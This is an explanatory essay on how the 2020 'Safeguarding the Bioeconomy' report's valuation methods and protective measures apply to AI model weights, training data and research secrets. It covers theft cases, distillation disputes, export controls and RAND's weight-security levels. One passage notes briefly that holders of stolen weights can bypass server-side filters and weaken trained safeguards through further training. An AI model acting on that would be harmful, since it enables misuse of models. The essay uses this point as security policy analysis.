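# The National Academies' "Safeguarding the Bioeconomy" (2020) and the protection of AI models, data and research

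## What the 2020 report examined and how it valued biotechnology

Biotechnology uses living organisms and biological processes to make products. These include genetically modified crops, enzymes, drugs, fuels and synthetic spider silk, and the economic activity around them is called the bioeconomy. The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) examines how much this activity is worth to the United States, how the country could lose its data and trade secrets to rivals, and how to prevent that without closing the research system that produces them. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a firm keeps secret instead of patenting. The National Academies are private institutions that advise the country on science. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requested and paid for the study.

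AI companies are similarly exposed, because much of what they own is information, which a rival can copy while leaving the original in place. The 2020 study examines how to value and protect assets of this kind in a field that depends on open exchange. Although the study is not about protecting AI, anyone who wants to protect AI research has to attempt both tasks.

A committee of 17 wrote the report, with members from biology, computer science, economics, law and national security. The National Academies convened the committee in December 2018. The intelligence office had asked it to map the bioeconomy, work out how to value it, identify economic and security risks and policy gaps, consider cybersecurity for biological data, and suggest ways to track new developments. The committee heard 36 speakers, took much of its evidence in open sessions, and used public statistics wherever it could.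 It did not rank the risks, for example by comparing theft with a decline in research funding.

The first recommendation in "Safeguarding the Bioeconomy" was to define the bioeconomy as economic activity "driven by research and innovation in the life sciences and biotechnology" and enabled by advances in engineering and computing. The definition describes a way of making things rather than a particular industry, so it can cover new inventions, but this also causes most of the measurement problems described below.

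The committee sorted the risks into three classes. The first is failure to support the bioeconomy's growth, through too little research funding, too few skilled workers, or anything else that damages the conditions for developing new products. The second is theft or corruption of information and unequal access to it. Access can be unequal without theft, since some countries can use data that American researchers publish while withholding their own data from those researchers. The third is misuse, such as engineering a pathogen to attack crops or people.

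*Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* makes nine recommendations. They cover the definition of the bioeconomy, better economic data, a coordinating body in the White House, research funding and talent (including foreign scientists), supply chains and the review of foreign investment, cybersecurity, the upkeep of biological databases, shared warnings about cyberattacks, and international cooperation.

### From six segments to $959.2 billion

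The committee called its valuation a pilot experiment. It first chose six segments for which some economic data existed: genetically modified crops; biobased industrial materials, such as fuels, chemicals and plastics; pharmaceuticals; consumer products, such as genetic tests; research services; and the design of treatments from biological data. It then matched these as far as possible to the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), the numbered codes US statistical agencies use to classify businesses. The valuation also included medical instruments and publicly funded research.

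Few of the codes separate biological production from other kinds. Ethanol is counted under a petroleum code, and soy ink under printing inks. So the committee estimated what share of each code was biological, taking many shares from a 2018 study by Daystar and colleagues for the Department of Agriculture. For each share it estimated value added, which is the value of what an industry sells minus what it buys from other industries. Adding up value added avoids the double counting that would come from adding up sales, where the same corn would count once as grain and again as part of the ethanol. Over all industries, value added sums to roughly GDP.

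Drug manufacturing (code 325412), for example, had about $124.5 billion of value added in 2016, according to the National Academies table. Based on the literature, the committee assumed that biological drugs made up 25 percent of this, or $31.1 billion. To estimate what the share could be with existing technology, it used 80 percent, the level the world's leading firm had reached in 2014, which gives a potential of $99.6 billion.

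The other 75 percent, $93.4 billion of conventional drugs, has its own line in the table and also counts toward the total, because the committee's segment includes "other pharmaceuticals". The 25 percent assumption therefore changes how the value is divided between the two lines but not the estimated size of the bioeconomy. Conventional drugs are the largest single line, at 23 percent of the direct total. The estimated share does affect the total in plastics, where the committee counted just under $1 billion of biobased plastic products, against a potential of $68.4 billion.

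The lines total $402.5 billion, or 2.2 percent of GDP in 2016. The report's summary gives a larger figure, $959.2 billion, because the committee multiplied the direct sums to include indirect effects (the business that biotechnology brings to suppliers and distributors) and induced effects (the resulting household spending).

| | Direct value added, 2016 ($ billion) | Multiplier | With indirect and induced effects ($ billion) |
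|---|---|---|---|
| Private industry | 343.7 | 2.5 | 859.3 |
| Government, universities and nonprofits | 58.7 | 1.7 | 99.9 |
| Total | 402.5 | | 959.2 |
| Share of GDP | 2.2% | | 5.1% |

More than half of the report's total comes from the multipliers, which the committee acknowledged are rough. Daystar and colleagues' results implied a multiplier of 2.92 for biobased industries, while an earlier study estimated 2.41 for manufacturing as a whole. The committee used 2.5 and wrote that it could not be more precise without further study. The total would have passed $1.1 trillion if it had used 2.92.

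A bigger problem is that "5.1 percent of GDP" is not a share of GDP in the way that 2.2 percent is, because it includes a multiplier. If a multiplier of 2.5 were applied to every industry in the country, the total would be two and a half times GDP. *Developing a National Measure of the Economic Contributions of the Bioeconomy* (Highfill and Chambers, 2023), a feasibility study from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis, quotes only the direct figure of $402.5 billion when it describes the committee's result. It also warns against treating indirect and induced effects as directly caused by the original spending. A similar gap appears in the conference paper *Measuring the U.S. Biomanufacturing Economy*, which puts American biomanufacturing at $438.8 billion directly and $1,363.8 billion with its supply chain and other indirect effects. For most purposes, the direct figure is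 the one to use.

The committee nonetheless thought its total might be too low. Biological production continues to replace other production without industry codes recording the change, and the National Academies note that synthetic biology has no code at all. The estimate also leaves out the use of biological data in patient care, and a modest allowance for this would raise the potential figure by 38 percent. Environmental gains are excluded too, since GDP does not change when biofuel replaces gasoline of the same value. The committee acknowledged that it might also have overestimated the total by attributing too much of an industry to biology. It appears to have done this with conventional drugs.

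### Databases as assets

The committee wanted a satellite account for the bioeconomy instead of a pilot experiment. A satellite account is a set of official statistics, tied to the national accounts, that combines data on an activity spread over many industries. Tourism already has one. In its second recommendation, the committee asked the Bureau of Economic Analysis to build the account and to count databases of biological information in it as assets.

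The case for counting databases is that they support research and commercial products, as GenBank, a public collection of genetic sequences, does. The federal centre that runs GenBank cost about $134 million in 2019, which the National Academies thought very small beside the likely benefits, though nobody had measured those. Private databases are hard to value because company accounts generally show an intangible asset only after someone has bought it in a merger or acquisition, and omit what a firm built for itself. If a database missing from the accounts is stolen, no loss is recorded.

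National accountants value such assets at replacement cost. They take each year's investment, subtract what the existing stock has lost through ageing, and carry the result forward:

stock this year = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year + new investment

The calculation needs yearly investment figures in constant prices and a depreciation rate, and the accountant then converts the result to today's prices. The committee had private investment figures only for 2016 and no settled depreciation rate for biological data, so it could not value the stock. It suggested estimating the rate from how people use the public databases, since the number of users was growing faster than the number of sequences.

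Follow-up has been slow. An executive order of September 2022 told the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study the idea, and Highfill and Chambers reported in March 2023. They found that a broad account, including farming and forestry, was technically feasible at a typical initial cost of about $2 million a year. They judged an account of biotechnology alone, which is closer to what the committee had defined, "likely infeasible at this time" because the data did not exist and experts did not agree on what to include. It is hard even to say when an innovation has become standard practice. There was more progress on databases. The international rules for national accounts excluded databases that organisations build for their own use, but Highfill and Chambers expected a 2025 revision to include them. Early research at the bureau put investment in these databases at about $186 billion in 2021 across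 the whole economy.

The industry codes have hardly changed since the 2020 report, so an official count of the kind the committee wanted still lacks its basic categories. New product codes for some biobased plastics will yield data only in the late 2020s. For the 2022 revision of the industry codes, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) accepted advice to continue research on biobased manufacturing. USDA's *Measuring the Bioeconomy* (2023) then set out proposals for new codes, citing the 2020 report. In July 2026 OMB asked for comments on the next revision. Its advisory panel had concluded that separate codes for renewable chemicals and biobased products were not warranted for that revision. A coalition that includes NASDA, the association of state agriculture departments, objected that a 2018 law calls for those codes. Biofuels Digest's *NCGA pushes for bio classifications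 in NAICS* reports that the corn growers' association has also asked OMB to reconsider.

### What an account of AI would count

An account of AI would be harder to draw up than one of the bioeconomy. The National Academies borrowed a typology from the economist Scott Stern that sorts technologies by how many industries they reach and how much of each industry they change. Biotechnology reaches many industries but changes only parts of them. AI belongs with electricity among the general-purpose technologies, which reach nearly every industry and change the whole of it. The committee could easily leave steelmaking out of the bioeconomy, but it is harder to decide whether an account of AI should include a steelmaker that schedules its furnaces with AI, or any other firm that uses the technology. A workable account would probably have to cover the making of AI and leave its use to other statistics.

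On that narrower footing, four kinds of asset matter:

- Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model what it is. Whoever holds the file and enough computing power can run the model. Software and research are the nearest existing categories in the national accounts.
- Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Where a developer has assembled it in-house, it raises the same accounting problem as a private gene database.
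- Research know-how is the knowledge of which methods work and which have failed. Some of it is in code and documents, and some only in the heads of staff.
- Computing power means chips and the data centres that house them. Accountants can treat these as ordinary equipment.

Computing power is the easiest of these to count and the only one that nobody can copy over a network. Know-how is probably the hardest. One approach, which the economist Daniel Rock tried in 2018, is to estimate investment in AI from the skills that employees list on LinkedIn. The committee thought the same method might work for biological data.

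The depreciation rate for model weights would also be largely a guess, because weights do not wear out but lose commercial value when a better model appears. For data, the committee cited the economist Hal Varian's point that each addition to a training set improves a model's accuracy by less than the one before, but answered that gains may continue as long as people find new datasets to combine, as with genomes and records of how people live.

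A company's market value can't replace this kind of valuation, because it measures something different from value added. Value added is what a business contributes in one year, measured as its sales minus its purchases. Market value is the price of the entire company, including the profits investors expect in later years. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading. That is about two and a half times the direct value added of the whole American bioeconomy in 2016, but the comparison is meaningless. If the developer's shares rise 10 percent the next day, its market value grows by $100 billion, while its value added can't have changed by nearly that much. Market value also covers the staff, brand and contracts, not just the model weights, and it doesn't exist for developers that have never sold shares.

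Training cost fails as a measure of value added for a different reason. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model, $70 million of it on rented computing and $30 million on its own staff. If national accountants value the model at what it cost to make, the developer's value added from the work is $30 million. The other $70 million is a purchase, which the accountants count as value added at the computing provider and its suppliers. Comparing the full $100 million with a value-added figure therefore counts the computing twice. The cost of a training run is closer to the "new investment" term in the replacement-cost formula, but it omits the failed experiments from which the developer learned what to run.

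Official statistics are of little help so far. AI has no industry code, according to the Georgetown University Library, though some AI research falls under a broad code for research in engineering and the sciences. The American Enterprise Institute's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025) argues that traditional classifications are failing to capture the spread of generative AI, and collects proposals for tracking the movement of skilled workers instead. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has a satellite account for the digital economy, which had gross output of $3.7 trillion in 2021. The breakdown that Highfill and Chambers reproduce has lines for software, hardware and cloud services, among others, but none for AI. An AI developer's income would be spread across these lines, much as soy ink is counted within printing ink.

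The 2020 report's documented influence is on how the bioeconomy is measured, where the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Department of Agriculture both used it as a starting point. It has hardly been used as a precedent for AI, and no published work seems to develop the comparison at length. The committee did not draw this analogy, and each parallel needs separate evidence about AI.

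## How biotechnology secrets and AI models are taken

Trade secrets are a large part of what a biotechnology company has to lose. According to the National Academies, many companies keep their methods secret because a patent protects an invention but also publishes it. Patents also became harder to get after a 2012 Supreme Court ruling. The share of applications that one biotechnology unit of the US patent office rejected as ineligible subject matter rose from 10.5 percent to 55.5 percent, which probably pushed more companies toward secrecy.

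Chapter 7 of the 2020 report describes how a rival can get biotechnology secrets through an employee, through a computer network, or by buying the company that owns them. AI developers are exposed to all three methods and also to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model.

### Employees

In the committee's main example, prosecutors charged four former employees of the American drug company Genentech with stealing trade secrets for JHL Biotech, a company in Taiwan. JHL wanted to make biosimilars, which are close copies of another company's biological drugs. In its lawsuit against JHL, Genentech alleged that hundreds of confidential files were downloaded from a secure document system. The files covered testing methods, drug formulation, quality criteria, and procedures for setting up and running sterile factories.

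A rice breeder at Ventria Bioscience in Kansas took seeds of rice that the company had engineered to produce human proteins. The breeder did not need to copy any documents, because each seed contains the engineered genes and a grower can produce more seed from it.

The nearest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages about Google's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that much of the material concerned TPUs, the chips Google designs for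 AI. Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, in 2023. Business Today (2026) reports that the company proposed to train large AI models, and that prosecutors cited documents about replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform for China.

In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside Ding's espionage convictions and acquitted him on those counts, because the evidence did not establish that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing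 AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

These cases are better evidence of employees helping companies than of governments directing those employees. The Genentech accusation involved a commercial competitor, and in Ding's case only the alleged link to a government failed in court. But even an unskilled thief took thousands of pages from Google, which is a reason to worry about what a competent one could take.

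### Network intrusion

The committee's main evidence on hacking is a timeline of 43 incidents and announcements from February 2015 to July 2019, which it took from a draft study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The timeline is weak evidence about trade secrets, although the National Academies present it as proof that bioeconomy companies are major targets. Most entries are breaches of patient data or ransomware attacks at hospitals, insurers and other health-care organisations, and one concerns a water treatment plant. Only a few, such as an intrusion at Bayer and compromised emails at Sangamo Therapeutics, involve companies whose research a rival would want, and the entries do not record what the intruders took.

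The committee expected standard security tools to deal with most attacks. It was more worried about foreign intelligence agencies, which can also use what a former National Security Agency official called "burglary, bribery, and blackmail". An employee who is bribed or coerced by an agency is already behind the company's firewalls, so a state's best intrusion may look much like an insider theft.

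Hackers have already stolen information from AI companies. Toner told the senators that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Much of it could probably help train advanced models.

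The OpenAI case also shows that a valuable secret can be short. Toner calls this kind of research know-how "algorithmic secrets". Many can be stated in a few sentences, so an intruder who reads the right internal message may not need to take anything else.

Model weights are much bulkier. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to remove, and the Mercor hackers took about that much. These intrusions and Ding's theft show that AI companies are vulnerable, but none of them involved the weights of a leading model. Public cases are an incomplete guide, because a company may never notice that someone has copied a file, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

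People who work on AI security rate the danger highly. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements by importance, and they put first a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The ranking reflects judgements about risk, not a count of thefts, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security products or services.

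### Buying the company

A rival with enough money can buy a company instead of stealing its secrets. ChemChina, a Chinese state-owned chemical company, bought the Swiss seed and pesticide maker Syngenta for $43 billion. The deal included Syngenta's entire American business, with more than 4,000 employees, 33 research sites, and 31 production and supply sites. State-run financial institutions provided part of the money, and critics argue that state-directed investment on this scale distorts world markets. The purchase was legal, and it gave ChemChina experienced staff and working laboratories, which it could not have gotten by stealing files.

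Nothing comparable has happened to the leading American AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all still American companies, and a foreign state company that tried to buy one would face a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can recommend that the president block a deal. But a smaller purchase might be enough, because a minority stake can give an investor access to unpublished technical information. Since 2018, CFIUS has had the power to review some investments of that kind. Hiring researchers is cheaper still, and they often take knowledge of algorithmic secrets with them when they move between companies or countries.

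Governments can also demand technology from companies in exchange for access to their markets, as American trade officials accuse China of doing. China has little of this leverage over AI developers that already restrict access to their models there.

The committee also worried about ordinary commerce with BGI, a Chinese company that offers DNA sequencing at very low prices. If American health-care providers send BGI samples, it could keep the genetic data. The seller would then be learning from its customers. Distillation works the other way around, and the 2020 report has no close match for it.

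### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The developer of a weaker model, the "student", sends many questions or tasks to a stronger model, the "teacher", saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn from the steps as well as the results. The developer can do this without access to the teacher's weights, because it needs only the answers that any customer can buy.

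Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and Google now uses it to make the faster, cheaper Flash versions of its large Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models, and Toner writes that people in the field largely accept this as long as the result does not compete with the original. The current dispute is about competitors who distil a model against its developer's terms of service.

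In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI unit, Qwen, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters figures in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Writes To Elizabeth Warren, Tim Scott, Accuses Alibaba* (2026).

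That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A busy ordinary customer could easily match this, so volume alone would not identify most of the accounts. Anthropic would have had to find a pattern across many accounts.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

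Some of the dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek first published R1. The agencies may mean the later versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released, but then the period they give is wrong.

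*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic treated its February accusation as a matter of national security and used it to support American controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic's interest in that policy is a reason to want independent evidence, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

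How much distillation improved the Chinese models is much less clear than how many questions their developers asked. The NSA, CISA and FBI argue that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Five months earlier, Toner had concluded that public information was not enough to determine how much distillation mattered. She thought it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, because it supplies only part of the training process and Chinese researchers are innovative themselves.

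The agencies may know more than they can publish, but the argument they give is not strong. The number of exchanges measures how hard a company tried, and a company might try hard for a modest gain. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results, but only the companies concerned could do this for their own models. The White House has been more careful. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in a memo of products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", which leaves open the possibility that they are worse at everything else.

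It is also doubtful that distillation is legally theft. Toner describes it as a breach of the developers' terms of service, a contractual matter. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but AI developers sell their models' answers to millions of people. The law also generally allows a buyer to study a product to find out how it works. The best argument that distillation is theft is that the buyers lied about who they were. Toner adds that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court could treat this as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

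Fortune (2026) compares Anthropic's complaint with the company's own record. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The comparison is embarrassing for Anthropic, but its record does not entitle anyone else to open false accounts. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, avoids the question of ownership and argues that the government should act to keep American AI capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

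### What the taker gains

The value of a stolen asset depends on what else the taker needs before it is of any use.

| Asset | What it provides | What the taker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-manufacturing files | Tested methods for making and checking a drug | A factory, skilled staff and regulatory approval |
| Engineered seeds | A living crop that reproduces | Land, processing and approval to sell the product |
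| AI chip designs | Plans for the hardware | Access to an advanced chip factory |
| Algorithmic secrets | Better ways to build and train a model | Data, engineers and computing power |
| A model's answers | Training data | A model of its own and computing power to train it |
| Model weights | A finished model | Computing power to run it |

The Genentech files would have saved JHL a lot of work, including some of the work of setting up a factory. But JHL would still have had to build the factory, staff it, and satisfy regulators that its drugs were safe and worked like the originals. These steps take time, during which regulators or courts could intervene. Chip designs have a similar limitation. Toner notes that they are of little use without access to leading-edge production, nearly all of which belongs to one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

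Using stolen model weights requires nothing equivalent to building a factory or getting a drug regulator's approval. Whoever copies the weights gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Computing power is still a constraint, because serving a leading model to large numbers of users takes many advanced chips, and the United States restricts exports of some of those chips. A thief with a narrower purpose, such as running cyberattacks, could manage with far fewer.

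Someone who takes a model can also remove its safeguards. Some, such as filters and account bans, are enforced on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Others come from training, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken them with further training. Kratsios raised the same concern about distilled models, whose developers decide which safeguards to include. A stolen drug process has no such safeguards to remove.

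Some biological assets are more like AI model weights. Ventria's seeds are probably the best match, because they are a finished product that anyone with a field can copy. A DNA sequence is even easier to steal, since it is only text, and commercial suppliers will make DNA to order. But someone who has only the sequence does not know how the organism will behave or how to grow it in quantity. The committee thought that predicting an organism's behaviour from its genes would require a much deeper understanding of biology.

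Stolen model weights go out of date. Once a better model appears, the thief has to steal again or learn to build models, and algorithmic secrets are more useful for that than weights. Human genetic data stays useful much longer, because a person's genome remains relevant to their relatives and descendants. A country that takes American genetic data and withholds its own ends up with a larger collection than the United States has.

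## The report's protective measures and their AI counterparts

Five of the 2020 report's nine recommendations concern protection. The government has acted on some of them, usually late and in a different form. Each of the five has a counterpart in AI, though several of these counterparts are still proposals.

### Coordination from the White House

The committee wanted a coordinating body because no agency was responsible for biotechnology as a whole. One department might fund a foreign collaboration while another tried to stop it. The committee recommended that senior White House officials lead the body and that science, economic, regulatory and security agencies belong to it. Each science agency would watch for new technologies and report to the body every two years, so that the national strategy kept up with the science.

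The committee did not specify the coordinating body's legal form. A president can set up a working group quickly, but the next president can end it as easily. Congress can instead create a body by law, as it did with the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the research of 20 departments and agencies.

President Biden's executive order of September 2022 put the national security adviser in charge of coordinating biotechnology policy across the government. President Trump revoked the order in March 2025.

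The following month, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that reports to Congress, proposed that Congress create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office inside the Executive Office of the President. This would be more durable because a president could not abolish the office by order, though a president could still ignore it. The commission's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) also recommends that Congress spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years.

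The coordinator for AI is new. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump announced an agency called AI Force in mid-September 2026. On 29 September he ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October, is therefore probably the same project under another name. It answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

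The task force is as senior as any body the National Academies committee had in mind. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office paid for the 2020 study. The other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of the four runs a science agency, although the task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks.

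It is less clear what the task force will do. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. For now the government relies on a voluntary accord that six AI developers signed in September, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The task force rests on a president's announcement and a voluntary accord, so it has the same weakness as Biden's order.

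### Foreign investment, supply chains and exports

Biotechnology start-ups are the companies most likely to need foreign money, because their work is often too applied for a university and too risky for an established company. When CFIUS reviews a foreign investment in a start-up, the security risk can depend on whether the company's unpublished method is valuable, which few security officials can judge. The National Academies committee therefore recommended that scientists and economists from other agencies, with access to classified information, advise the reviewers.

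The same experts would identify the supplies essential to American biotechnology. The committee was most concerned about materials with a single foreign source, because a foreign government could cut them off.

In September 2022 Biden signed a separate order requiring CFIUS to consider how a deal would affect American leadership in several technologies, including biotechnology and AI. The order did not create the expert group that the National Academies committee had described.

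Congress took stronger action on supplies with the BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from hiring contractors who would use such equipment or services for the federal work. OMB has until 18 December 2026 to publish the list of companies. Earlier versions of the bill named BGI, the Chinese sequencing company, and WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug manufacturer. The final law names neither and relies on OMB's list, which draws in part on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies.

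The Act will be hard to apply quickly. The Commission cites a 2024 trade-group survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on WuXi AppTec or other China-based companies for some part of their manufacturing. Finding a new manufacturer and satisfying regulators that the drug is still the same takes time, so the law lets some existing contracts continue for up to five years.

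American controls on AI chips exploit China's dependence on American designs, whereas the BIOSECURE Act tries to reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers could previously rent such chips in other countries without importing them. The rule may also make stolen model weights less useful.

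In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

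An export licence requirement would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would have ignored it. Its main use would have been to stop developers from putting weights in poorly protected data centres abroad.

The committee warned that export controls can also reduce American competitiveness. If a foreign customer can buy something equivalent elsewhere, the American company loses the sale and its competitor gains money for research, while the customer gets the technology anyway. A control is therefore most useful when nobody else can supply the product. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from an AI policy think tank, puts China's AI sector about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that is right, a control on a new model's weights would protect an advantage of less than a year. Controls on chips can protect an advantage for longer, until Chinese factories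 can make equally good chips in the same quantity.

### Standard cybersecurity and the five security levels

The committee gave conventional advice on cybersecurity because it expected ordinary tools to stop most attacks. It recommended that everyone in the bioeconomy adopt established practices, such as training researchers to recognise attacks and following the Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also recommended that some organisations appoint a chief information security officer. The committee aimed this advice mostly at small companies and universities, which may not realise that they are targets.

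The recommendation was voluntary, and protection remains uneven. *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure* (Holko, Wilbanks and Howell, 2026) still describes American biological data as insecure, and warns that poorly protected sequencing machines and laboratory software can expose a company's industrial processes. The Commission wants Congress to ensure that biotechnology infrastructure and data count as "critical infrastructure", the category for services such as power and water that receive special federal help. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urges the same status for AI, with CISA in charge.

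Ordinary security tools are less adequate for AI, because leading developers expect attacks from foreign intelligence agencies. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The attackers' budgets are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Attacker's budget |
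|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making a modest effort | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The committee's standard practices belong near the bottom of this scale. They would stop many criminals, but not an agency that can recruit an employee or spend years looking for an unknown flaw.

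The levels have become a common vocabulary in AI security. Google DeepMind, for example, refers to them in its policy on how well to protect models with dangerous abilities. But a level describes an attacker, so engineers still need to know what to build to meet it. Gekker and colleagues write that the technical controls, access rules and monitoring required for SL3, SL4 and SL5 have yet to be specified. Until they are, two companies can both claim SL3 and mean different things by it.

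IFP, a Washington think tank, sorts the work needed for SL5 into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. Software alone is a huge job, since a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines. Gekker and colleagues' experts gave high priority to two hardware projects:

- Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so that someone who takes control of the server still cannot read them.
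- A secure weight module would be a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and is built to resist attempts to extract them.

Neither would stop an employee from describing a training method to a competitor. To address that risk, Gekker and colleagues suggest stricter limits on what each person can see and government help with background checks, which would be repeated during employment.

AI companies have begun hiring for counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

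Others think companies cannot do this alone. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the security of leading AI developers as its own responsibility. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, more mildly proposes that agencies share their intelligence and security expertise. IAPS proposes that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to developers and data centres that hold leading models. The agencies may need to improve first. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*.

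A more basic disagreement is whether SL5 is a sensible goal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that security that could withstand a superpower is implausible. They would secure weights against terrorists and other rogue actors, and rely on deterrence between major states, each of which could sabotage a rival's most threatening AI projects. IFP, by contrast, wants the United States to have the option of SL5, and IAPS wants a small trial to find out what advanced protection would cost.

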